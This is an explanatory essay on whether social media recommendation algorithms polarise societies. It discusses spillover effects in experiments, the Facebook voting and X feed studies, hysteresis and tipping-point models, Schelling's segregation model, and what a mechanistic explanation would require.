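An invented example shows how much interference could matter. Suppose a new ranking system directly raises a person's affective gap by 0.03 standard deviations, and people also take on some of their contacts' hostility, each moving by a further 0.6 of the average shift among their contacts.

A small experiment gives the new system to a few thousand scattered users. Almost none of their contacts have it, so the contacts don't shift, and the experiment finds 0.03. If the platform gives the system to everyone, each person first moves by 0.03. Their contacts have moved by 0.03 as well, which adds 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018. That extra shift adds another 0.6 × 0.018 = 0.0108, and so on in ever smaller steps. The total shift, s, settles where it equals the direct effect plus 0.6 of itself:

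s = 0.03 + 0.6s, so s = 0.03 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.075

The platform-wide effect is two and a half times the effect measured in the experiment. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the platform-wide effect is about 1.9 points on the feeling thermometer, compared with 0.75 in the experiment.

Spillovers can also be negative. People who notice their friends becoming more hostile might be put off and move the other way, by 0.6 of their friends' average shift. The small experiment would still measure 0.03, but the platform-wide effect would be 0.03 / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.019. The table gives the shift in one person's affective gap, in standard deviations, under both assumptions.

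| Who has the new system | Spillover of +0.6 | Spillover of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 |
| Only this person | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| A random half of users, including this person | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| A random half of users, but not this person | 0.023 | −0.006 |
| Everyone except this person | 0.045 | −0.011 |
| Everyone | 0.075 | 0.019 |

The rows for a random half of users show that a bigger experiment of the same kind would not detect the spillover. A positive spillover shifts treated and untreated people alike by 0.023, because both groups have the same mix of contacts. Treated people shift by 0.053 in total, so when the researcher subtracts one group's shift from the other's, the spillover cancels out and the difference is still 0.03.

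The example uses a version of a standard model that Eckles and colleagues also analyse. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − spillover), so it rises steeply as the spillover approaches 1. A spillover of 0.2 multiplies the effect by 1.25, and a spillover of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. Nobody has measured the spillover for affective polarisation on a social media platform.

### The Facebook voting experiments

Researchers have measured spillovers for voting. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their feeds encouraging them to vote. The message included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 600,000 people saw the same message without the pictures, and about 600,000 others saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person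 experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, then used public records to check whether 6.3 million of these users had voted.

The message with pictures raised turnout among its recipients by 0.39 percentage points, while the message without pictures had no effect. To measure the spillover, the researchers compared the friends of people who had received the message with the friends of people in the control group. Each close friend who received the message made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers counted a friendship as close if it was in the fifth with the most interaction on the site, and the average user had about ten close friends. Other friends had no detectable influence on voting.

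Scaled up, these figures come to about 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. Comparing only recipients with non-recipients would have missed four fifths of the total. The indirect figure is uncertain, though, because the observed effect on close friends, 0.224 points, was only modestly outside the range expected by chance. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the treatments in simulations, 95% of the estimates for close friends fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points.

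Facebook repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Social influence and political mobilization*). Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to the messages and 73.91% among those assigned to none, a gap that could be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimated effect to 0.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend assigned to the banner at the top of the feed raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 points. Under a stricter definition of friendship, with five close friends per person, the messages produced about 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

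Both experiments support the claim that comparing individuals can miss most of an effect. The platform-wide effect was between five and six times the direct effect in 2010 and three times in 2012, so the multiplier of two and a half in the invented example is not unrealistically high.

The voting experiments are weaker evidence about polarisation, because the message asked for a single act on a single day and most people already approve of voting. The 2012 experiment also tested posts in the news feed itself that told people their friends had voted, and these had no detectable spillover to close friends. Bond and colleagues suspect that some of the influence in 2010 passed between people face to face. The voting results are a reasonable guide to political hostility if it also spreads through conversations between close friends, but not if it spreads mainly through strangers' posts.

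Small average effects can also matter when a collective outcome depends on crossing a threshold. Bond and colleagues note that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. A change in turnout too small for most experiments to detect could have reversed that result.

### Which way the bias runs

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect interference to bias estimates towards zero in most cases. Eckles and colleagues prove that it must do so under a certain condition. They use a linear model in which a person's outcome is a baseline plus a separate contribution from each treated user, including the person themselves. An ordinary experiment recovers only the contributions people make to their own outcomes, while the platform-wide effect also includes the contributions they make to one another's. If none of these contributions is negative, the experiment cannot overstate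 the platform-wide effect. If some are negative, the direction of the bias depends on whether the positive or the negative contributions are larger in total.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues support the claim that spillovers on social media usually hide effects by citing *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which describes the system Facebook built to measure interference. The bias ran in opposite directions in the two experiments that the paper describes in detail.

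One experiment tested a new design for replying to Stories, the short-lived posts at the top of the app. The design hid most emojis behind an extra tap, and viewers who had it sent about 24% fewer emoji replies. A comparison of individual users found no detectable change in the emoji replies that creators received, because each creator had viewers with both designs. When Facebook gave whole clusters of connected users the same design, the replies that creators received fell by 6.4%. This is probably still far less than the drop if everyone had the new design, because every reply sent is also received, so replies received would have to fall by about as much as replies sent.

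In the other experiment, Facebook moved job adverts with few applicants up the list and counted applications to jobs that had none so far. The comparison of individual users showed a 71.8% increase, but the increase was 49.7% when the company randomised whole commuting areas. Comparing individual users overstated the effect because treated users had applied to some of the neglected jobs first, so applications to the same jobs from users in the control group no longer counted.

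Karrer and colleagues give a similar example from food delivery. If a new feature makes some customers order faster, they take drivers away from everyone else, and the feature seems to speed up ordering more than it really does. Effects are likely to be exaggerated in this way wherever people compete for something scarce. Attention is scarce on social media, so a tool that wins its users a larger audience may do little for anyone once everybody has it. Hostility is different, because one person's anger does not limit how angry others can be. This is a fair reason to expect the spillover in polarisation to be positive, but the spillover still needs to be measured.

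Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of experiments overestimating a collective effect. Community Notes are corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts on X. Experiments found that the notes had a sizeable effect, but a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted that the programme would hardly change how much misinformation people see. Influential accounts spread much of it before a note appears, and many posts never get one. Later observations confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement much. The overestimate was due more to timing and coverage than to interference.

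### The size of an unmeasured spillover

An unmeasured spillover widens, in both directions, the range of platform-wide effects that fit an experiment's result, so it is not evidence of a large effect. Karrer and colleagues encountered this problem at Facebook, where engineers sometimes claimed that interference had hidden the benefits of a disappointing change. The company could then test the claim with a network experiment, but Karrer and colleagues expect that many changes to the platform do not need one, because the interference is weak.

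The multiplier also cannot turn every null result into evidence that recommendation systems polarise. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) compares the first Meta results with predictions made beforehand. When reshares were removed, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on affective polarisation ran from a fall of 0.005 standard deviations to a rise of 0.030. Multiplied by two and a half, that becomes a fall of 0.013 to a rise of 0.075. If anything, a positive spillover of this kind would make it more likely that removing reshares from everyone's feed increases polarisation.

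A feed could still have a large collective effect even if its direct effect on users' feelings is zero. In the invented example, influence passes from one person's feelings to another's, so a direct effect of zero stays at zero. But a feed might change what people post without changing how they feel, and their posts might then affect others. Something similar happened in the Stories experiment, where changing viewers' screens altered what creators received. An experiment that surveys only the people whose feeds it changed would miss such an effect.

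Eckles had guessed that every effect on the survey measures would be 0.02 standard deviations or smaller. The standard errors were 0.01 or more, so the experiments had low statistical power and would often have missed effects of that size.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge estimates what happens when a person sees different posts. Stray and colleagues write that its design cannot estimate the second-order effects of changing the feed for all users. They expect a full roll-out to have a larger effect, partly because less polarised people liked and shared less polarising content in earlier experiments. Under the assumptions of the invented example, their measured reduction of 0.027 standard deviations would become 0.068 with a positive spillover and 0.017 with a negative one, and their data are consistent with either.

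In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, tries to estimate the difference between what experiments measure and social media's total effect. The Meta experiments changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, whereas affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure, because they changed only part of the feed, for a short time, and didn't change what participants' friends and families saw. Spillovers alone could produce a multiplier that large only if people moved by 90 to 95% of their contacts' average shift, but the guess also allows for longer and heavier exposure.

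Cunningham still doubts that social media caused most of the growth in polarisation, for reasons unrelated to the experiments. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the increase since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also carry a lot of partisan argument. Cunningham adds that other countries have not seen a similar rise. This claim is more open to question, because Stray and colleagues cite research that found long-term increases elsewhere.

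## Why turning a feed off may not undo its effects

Most experiments on real feeds remove a feature for people who have used social media for years. Testing the effect of introducing one is harder, because almost everyone already uses social media, which leaves few comparable non-users, and because exposing people to something that may harm them raises ethical problems. A null result from a removal experiment shows that removing the feature changed little during the experiment. The feature may still have had an effect earlier if its effects wear off less readily than they build up.

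Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about the language app Duolingo. If researchers randomly selected long-standing users and had them stop their lessons for a week, their fluency would hardly drop, but that wouldn't mean years of lessons had taught them nothing. When people learn something faster than they forget it, a short withdrawal study understates what they learned.

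### Hysteresis, slow recovery and no effect

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history, so that removing a cause does not return the system to its earlier state. Two societies with identical feeds today could be polarised to different degrees because their feeds differed ten years ago.

In a slow recovery, by contrast, the system returns to its earlier state, but only after the experiment has ended. The Duolingo example is closer to this, since someone who gives up the lessons for good will probably forget most of the language eventually. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use "hysteresis" for both cases, which suits their purpose because either can cause a short study to miss an effect. They also compare social media to a match dropped on dry tinder, which is hysteresis in the strict sense because the fire keeps burning without the match. The difference matters to anyone who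 wants to repair the damage, because waiting is enough only if the system is recovering on its own.

Removing a feature for a few weeks would produce the same result if the feature had never had any effect. To tell the three cases apart, researchers would need to know what happens when people first get the feature and what happens long after they lose it.

### A town that stays hostile

Halving the cause of a shift does not always reverse the shift, as an invented town illustrates. Its residents become hostile to the other party if they encounter more than 30 hostile political remarks a week, and calm down if they encounter 30 or fewer. While the town is calm, all the remarks come from the feed. Once it is hostile, each resident also hears 25 a week from other residents.

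| Stage | From the feed | From other residents | Total | State of the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 0 | 10 | Calm |
| The feed becomes angrier | 40 | 0 | 40 | Turns hostile |
| A month later | 40 | 25 | 65 | Stays hostile |
| The platform halves exposure | 20 | 25 | 45 | Stays hostile |
| The platform cuts exposure by 90% | 4 | 25 | 29 | Turns calm |

A calm town becomes hostile when its feed exceeds 30 remarks, but it doesn't become calm again until the feed falls to 5. Halving the feed from 40 remarks to 20 therefore leaves the town hostile, even though the feed caused the hostility. A neighbouring town whose feed had never gone above 20 would still be calm. If residents supplied 35 remarks themselves, even shutting down the platform would not restore calm.

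Real people have different thresholds for changing their minds, so halving exposure in a real town would probably have a small effect rather than none. Many of the experiments on feeds also found a small effect. But they would have found the same if feeds had never mattered much, so the example shows only that a null result is compatible with a large past effect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

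Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning X's ranked feed on and of turning it off. In 2023 users of X could choose between the ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September, so roughly half had to switch. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

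Among the 1,206 people who had started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Among the 3,759 who had started with the ranked feed, the estimated effect of switching it off was 0.017 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Low statistical power can't explain the difference, because the switch-off group was three times as large. The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for that estimate, which excludes a move of 0.12 back in the liberal direction.

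Affective polarisation barely changed. The researchers combined it with partisanship in a single index, which changed by −0.004 standard deviations when the algorithm was on and by 0.002 when it was off.

The table shows some of the averages behind these results.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
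| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

On the three questions about opinions, people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along. This would be expected if ranking had shifted long-standing users' opinions earlier and the shift had lasted. The evidence is only suggestive, because randomisation makes people comparable only with others who started with the same feed.

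To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues had volunteers run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, one ranked and one chronological. The average post had 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feed. The feeds differed most in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 11.3% of posts in the ranked feed and 26.7% in the chronological one, while political activists wrote 27.3% and 21.5% respectively.

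The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. Those who switched it off did not change whom they followed. After the seven weeks, the researchers examined the chronological feeds of participants who had started with one and who ran the browser extension again. Posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common among those who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm, so it had changed the feed they would return to if they turned it off. The size of this change is uncertain because only 599 participants across the whole study ran the extension at the end.

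### People who choose a chronological feed

Randomisation cannot make the effects of switching the algorithm on and off fully comparable, because the people who started with a chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. People like this may react more strongly to new political content, while the algorithm may never have had much influence on those who kept the default, leaving little to undo when it was switched off.

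Gauthier and colleagues tested whether differences in background characteristics explained the asymmetry. When they reweighted each group to match the other's characteristics, the asymmetry remained. They also used those characteristics to predict who would have started with a chronological feed. If the characteristics explained the asymmetry, the effects should have varied with this prediction, but the researchers found no significant variation. Both checks rely on traits that the survey measured. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still lead people both to choose a chronological feed and to react differently to what they see.

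A press release from Nature Asia (2026) says the effects endure after people leave the ranked feed, but the study didn't test this, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. To test it, the researchers would have had to move the newcomers back to a chronological feed and survey them again some months later. Even if the effects do persist, seven weeks is too short to distinguish hysteresis from slow recovery.

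Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who was not involved in the experiment, considers its methods sound but warns against assuming that the effect would be conservative in other settings. The experiment covered active American users in one political period, and a similar algorithm could amplify other views in a country where other posts attract the most engagement.

### What the asymmetry means for polarisation

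Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting changes in which accounts people follow help explain why switching to a chronological feed had no political effects in the Meta study. This explanation is plausible for opinions on issues, but much less helpful for affective polarisation, which X's algorithm did not change even when people first switched it on.

Piccardi and colleagues shifted partisan feelings in both directions within a week by moving hostile posts, at least among people with political feeds. This is evidence against the possible reply that such feelings are too rigid to change in seven weeks. The result does not rule out hysteresis in a whole society, where slightly reducing a few people's hostility might leave everyone else's unchanged.

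The X experiment may be more informative about ideological polarisation. The conservative shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between the two parties' supporters on some issues. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Tipping points in models

A tipping point is a level beyond which a change starts to drive itself. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, looked for such levels with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow set rules and a group pattern results. Their model has 100 agents in two equal parties. Each agent also has a position on ten issues, assigned at random, so the parties start with no ideological differences. At each step, one agent meets another and moves either closer to that agent's positions or further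 away. The choice depends on how different the two are:

distance = β × party distance + (1 − β) × issue distance

Party distance is 0 for members of the same party and 1 for opponents, issue distance runs from 0 to 1, and β is the importance of party identity. The chance of moving closer is

1 / (1 + e^(10 × (distance − (1 − α))))

where α is intolerance. If α is 0.3, agents are more likely to move apart than together once the distance between them exceeds 0.7. The table applies the formula to two members of opposing parties, with invented values for β and issue distance.

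| Stage | β | Issue distance | Overall distance | Chance of moving closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party matters little | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 99% |
| Party identity strengthens | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 35% |
| The two drift apart on the issues | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 8% |
| Party identity weakens again | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 23% |

Party identity returns to its original level, but the two agents' chance of moving closer is 23% instead of 99%, because they now disagree about the issues themselves. In the full simulation with low intolerance (α = 0.1), polarisation fell only after party identity had dropped far below the level at which polarisation had risen sharply. With α at 0.3, polarisation never fell, even when party identity no longer counted.

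Macy and colleagues also simulated a common threat, such as a pandemic, by adding an issue on which everyone agreed at first. The threat brought the parties together when it was important enough, but became another thing to disagree about when it was less important. At some levels of importance in between, simulations with identical settings sometimes led to recovery and sometimes to further division.

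The model represents a group like a legislature, where everyone can meet everyone else, and it contains no recommendation system. Macy and colleagues do not claim that it makes accurate predictions. They warn that affective polarisation may not have tipping points of this kind, and they leave open whether changing Facebook's feed could reverse polarisation.

*Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* addresses partisan feelings directly. Its simulations settle into one of two stable states, with either weak identities and varied contacts or strong identities and homogeneous groups. The transition between them is sharp because contact with similar people strengthens identity, which in turn makes people prefer similar contacts. A summary from AISSR (2021), a social science institute at the University of Amsterdam, mentions tipping points and hysteresis, meaning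 that a system may not return to its earlier state when the earlier conditions are restored.

Recommendations themselves can create two stable states. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models people who average their neighbours' opinions with a recommended opinion, but give the recommendation less weight the further it is from what they already think. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and everyone receives the same recommendation. In the main example, a recommendation of up to about 0.78 leaves only one possible consensus, at the recommended opinion. If the system recommends 0.9, the model has stable solutions at 0.9 and near 0.05. A group that starts near 0.05 stays there, while a group first brought to 0.7 by a milder recommendation moves on to 0.9. The same feed can therefore have different results depending on what came before it, although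 the outcome in this model is agreement, not polarisation.

Hysteresis is common in such models. In *Consensus, Polarization and Hysteresis in the Three-State Noisy q-Voter Model*, Doniec, Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron (2022) varied how many people jointly influence an individual and found hysteresis for every group size above one. Some models also allow depolarisation. In the model from Qian and Asllani's (2025) *Explosive opinion spreading with polarization and depolarization via asymmetric perception*, it can be as abrupt as polarisation. A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a tipping point, but not whether people in a real country behave as assumed.

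Researchers have tried to connect these models to data. Lu, Gao and Szymanski fitted one to voting records from the US Congress in *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government*. Below a critical value of one parameter, polarisation in the model stabilises. Above that value, the system becomes either fully polarised or not polarised at all, depending on where it started. Macy and colleagues say the model has strong predictive power over 30 Congresses, but it describes legislators, not people reading feeds.

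Thurner, Hofer and Korbel's *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies* (2025) presents a model in which strong polarisation emerges abruptly once people have more than a critical number of social ties, and connects this to rising polarisation in recent decades. According to REMASS's *Why more social interactions lead to greater polarization in societies* (2025), the number of close ties has at least doubled in twenty years. But Science in Poland's *Connected, divided* reports that sociologists have questioned the assumed growth in close friendships, and *More social interactions, more polarization* (2026), a letter in the journal that published the model, is subtitled "The evidence is not there".

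### Countries that became less polarised

So far, irreversible polarisation of a whole society has appeared only in models. To observe even ordinary hysteresis, researchers would have to see a cause grow, polarisation rise with it, and polarisation then stay high after the cause returned to its old level. Records of polarisation alone cannot show this, because they do not track the causes.

The historical record counts against the idea that severe polarisation is usually permanent. Carnegie Endowment's *Reducing Pernicious Polarization* (2022) uses country experts' ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, where a score of 3 or more means supporters of opposing camps tend to treat each other with hostility. Between 1900 and 2020, countries fell below that level for at least five years 105 times, or in about half of the episodes in which they had reached it.

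Almost three quarters of these recoveries followed a major shock, such as a violent conflict, a foreign intervention or a change of regime, and only 14% led to low polarisation over the long term. None occurred in a full liberal democracy, mainly because very few such countries had ever become so polarised. Recoveries would tend to follow large shocks if polarisation sustains itself, but also if its original causes persisted until a war or a new regime removed them. Most of these 120 years also came before social media, so they offer little guidance on how a country would respond if its platforms stopped ranking posts.

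## What a mechanistic explanation has to show

Experiments on individual users mostly leave out how users influence one another, and models of tipping points include this influence only as an assumption. To explain how a recommendation system polarises a society, researchers would have to describe the steps that lead from recommendations to polarisation and show that those steps take place.

### Parts, activities and organisation

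Philosophers of science call this kind of explanation mechanistic. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. *Deconstructing Explanation by Mechanism* cites a review that found 24 rival definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most of the field now accepts, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it.

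In the greenhouse effect, the parts include the sun, the Earth's surface and certain gases. Sunlight passes through the gases and warms the surface, which gives off infrared radiation that the gases absorb. The organisation of the parts matters because energy that arrives as light cannot easily leave as infrared when the gases surround the Earth.

A mechanism differs from a sum because its result depends on how its parts are organised. A crowd's total weight is the same wherever people stand, but whether it jams at an exit depends on where they stand and who pushes whom. A mechanism may also involve chance and feedback loops, so it may not produce the same result every time.

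Every mechanism produces a particular phenomenon, so a proposed "mechanism of polarisation" is incomplete until its author specifies whether it produces affective polarisation, ideological polarisation or segregation.

### Coleman's diagram

According to Tranow, Becker and Beckers, sociologists who work with mechanisms try to specify the steps by which one thing leads to another. Many use a diagram that the sociologist James Coleman introduced in 1986, known as "Coleman's boat" because of its shape. It starts at the top left with a social condition, runs down to the situations of individuals (their beliefs, feelings and opportunities), across to their actions, and back up to a social outcome.

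Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, treats each arrow as a question that an explanation has to answer. Coleman's original diagram runs through the steps only once, so Ylikoski adds an arrow for feedback from people's actions to their own and other people's situations. The table applies the extended diagram to recommendation systems.

| Arrow | Question | In the feed case |
|---|---|---|
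| Social condition to individuals' situations | How does the condition affect people? | Ranking changes which posts users see (exposure), and this may change how they feel |
| Situations to actions | What do people then do differently? | Users reply, reshare, post, or follow other accounts (reaction) |
| Actions back to situations | How do these actions affect people later? | Reactions bring posts into other users' feeds and supply data for later predictions |
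| Actions to social outcome | How do many people's actions combine? | The population becomes more polarised, or does not |

Coleman used the diagram to find gaps in explanations. The sociologist Max Weber had argued that Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, that these values changed how they worked and traded, and that capitalism developed as a result. Coleman objected that Weber said almost nothing about how the conduct of many believers combined into an economic system. Popular accounts of social media often have the same gap. They explain at length why an angry post makes a reader angry, but not how the reactions of many readers combine to divide a country.

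The missing part is often feedback. Ylikoski illustrates this with another kind of ranking, the *US News* league table of American law schools. Applicants used it because it simplified a complicated choice. Most deans at first thought it incompetent and harmful, but they had to care about it once applicants did. Employers then began to treat a school's rank as a sign of its graduates' quality, which made the rank matter even more to applicants and deans. Schools changed whom they admitted, how they spent money and what they taught. An experiment that hid the table from a few hundred applicants would have measured its effect on their choices but missed most of these changes.

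Completing Coleman's diagram does not make an explanation true. Raub (2026) stresses in *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman's Diagram* that the diagram is distinct from theory and explanation.

### Averages, mediation and plausible stories

An average treatment effect can show that one thing causes another without showing how. People can know that smoking causes lung cancer, and act on it, without knowing what smoke does to a cell. But an average effect is a poor guide to what would happen under different conditions. For instance, the opposing effects of a chronological feed may cancel out one year but not the next.

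Statistical mediation analysis goes a step further by dividing an effect between possible routes. Suppose an experiment finds that a ranked feed widens people's affective gap by 3 points and shows them 20 more hostile posts a week. Among people with the same type of feed, each extra hostile post goes with a gap 0.1 points wider. The usual calculation is:

effect through hostile posts = 20 × 0.1 = 2 points

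effect by all other routes = 3 − 2 = 1 point

The least certain figure is the estimate that each hostile post widens the gap by 0.1 points. The experiment randomised who got the ranked feed, but not who saw more hostile posts within each group. Those people may see more because they were already hostile and follow angry accounts. If a hostile post widens the gap by only 0.025 points, this route accounts for half a point instead of two. Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising exposure itself, as Piccardi and colleagues did. Even then, an analysis that treats individuals separately covers only how exposure affects each person's feelings, and leaves out how that person affects everyone else.

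A plausible story may include every step of a mechanism without evidence for any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "how-possibly" accounts, which describe how parts might produce a phenomenon, from "how-actually" accounts, which describe how they do. It also warns of filler terms, words such as "activate" that stand in for a process nobody has yet found. "Amplify" is often a filler term in writing about feeds. The claim that an algorithm amplifies outrage does not specify the comparison feed, whose reactions count or which users see the result.

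### Schelling's model of segregation

The most famous how-possibly account in social science concerns housing. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) examined how far individual choices alone could separate two groups. In one version, 35 stars and 35 zeros represent people from the two groups, placed in random order along a line. Each person is content if at least half of their eight nearest neighbours belong to their own group. At the start, 26 of the 70 are discontented, and they take turns moving to the nearest spot that satisfies them. Each move changes the mix of neighbours both where the person leaves and where they arrive, so some people who were content become discontented and move too.

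After two rounds everyone is content, but 81.5% of neighbours are of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 have no neighbours of the other kind. Nobody wanted this much separation, and a line in which stars and zeros alternated would also have satisfied everyone. Schelling got similar results on a board of squares, where the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to at least four fifths.

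The model shows that researchers cannot infer people's preferences from the overall pattern. Likewise, if most people in an online network follow their own side, that does not prove that they wanted to avoid the other side, or that an algorithm separated them.

Whether the model explains any real city is a separate question. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor, and called the version that places people along a line "too abstract and artificial" to depict people choosing houses. In the notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi praises the model's beauty but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* defends the model's relevance, arguing that simulations with fairly simple preferences reproduce complex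 patterns in real cities and that surveys of preferences also support the model. This is better evidence than the original model offers, but a simulation can match a city's pattern even if other causes produced it.

The result may also depend on the exact form of the preferences. In Schelling's model, people are content on one side of a threshold and discontented on the other. The sociologists Bruch and Mare reported that segregation largely disappeared when people also responded to small changes in the mix. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, repeated the simulations and found that the reported results were wrong. The dispute could arise only because the outcome might depend on exactly how people respond to their neighbours, which introspection cannot establish.

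Schelling's two main papers on his models of segregation have more than 8,000 citations, but Ubarevičienė, van Ham and Tammaru (2024) found few empirical studies of housing that explicitly test the models, in *Fifty years after the Schelling's Models of Segregation*. Their results conflict. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein found that in most American cities White population flows changed abruptly once the minority share of a neighbourhood passed a point between 5% and 20%. In *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, Easterly used census data from the same decades and found more White flight from neighbourhoods with a high initial share of White residents than from mixed ones, which is hard to reconcile with tipping.

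Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, distinguished between two of Schelling's models by looking for predictions on which they differ. In one model, people care only about the racial mix within their own neighbourhood. In the other, they also care about the areas next to it. Only the second predicts that racial change will be concentrated at the edges of existing clusters, and the researchers found this pattern in more than 100 metropolitan areas between 1970 and 2000.

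The maps by Davis and colleagues also showed that an earlier average combined two processes with little in common. Card and colleagues had estimated that in 1970s Chicago, White population growth dropped by about 30 percentage points once a neighbourhood's minority share passed 5.7%. That figure combined suburbs that White people were moving into with city neighbourhoods that they were leaving. But the edge pattern does not prove that residents' preferences caused the change, because estate agents or lenders could also have produced it by treating border areas differently.

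### Evidence of a difference and evidence of a mechanism

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for longer. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that causal claims in medicine rest on two kinds of evidence: evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, and evidence that a mechanism links them. A standard example is the discovery that the bacterium *H. pylori* causes stomach ulcers. The two tended to occur together, but the claim became much more credible when researchers could explain how a bacterium survives in the stomach.

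Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, rejects the idea that researchers must identify a mechanism before they infer a cause. On the "black box" view, good evidence that a factor makes a difference is enough. This seems right where such evidence exists. If many countries were randomly assigned ranked or chronological feeds for ten years, a clear difference in polarisation would show that ranking matters, whatever the mechanism. No such experiment exists, so anyone reasoning from a few thousand users to a whole society has to know what would change at that scale.

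Another objection is that mechanisms are easy to invent. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, and gave some of them a placebo instead. Patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, died more than twice as often as those on the placebo. The first step of the mechanism was real, since the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but doctors were wrong to conclude that this would save lives. Cases like this help explain why evidence-based medicine ranks randomised trials above reasoning from mechanisms.

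It is easy to invent a mechanism that explains the result of an experiment on feeds, whichever way it turns out. Ranking might make people more hostile by showing them their opponents' worst posts, or less hostile by replacing political posts with holiday photographs.

Illari's subtler criticism, in *Mechanistic evidence*, is that Russo and Williamson's claim is ambiguous. It does not specify which mechanism researchers need evidence of, or how much evidence is enough. It also confuses the method that produces evidence with what the evidence is about. Separating the two removes some of the apparent conflict, because a randomised trial can itself provide evidence about a mechanism. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues did so for the step from exposure to feelings.

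### Requirements for the feed case

A claim that recommendation systems polarise a society through a particular mechanism should therefore meet five requirements.

1. Researchers have observed each step, from ranking to exposure as well as from exposure to feelings, on comparable platforms and in comparable periods.

2. They have measured the rule of interaction, meaning how far people move, and in which direction, when their contacts become more hostile or post different things.

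3. They have shown how the individual changes combine, usually with an agent-based model that uses the measured rules. The result has to be the kind of polarisation that the claim is about.

4. The combined effect is large enough. Suppose ranking makes hostile posts 23% more common than they would otherwise be. The experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts implies a direct effect of 2.48 degrees. The one in which they removed posts implies only about 0.4 degrees, if the effect is proportional to the number of posts. That is between a fourteenth and two fifths of the 6 points by which affective polarisation grows in a decade at the long-term American rate, and it applies only to users with political feeds like those in the study. A claim that ranking caused most of the growth would need spillovers or lasting effects to supply the rest.

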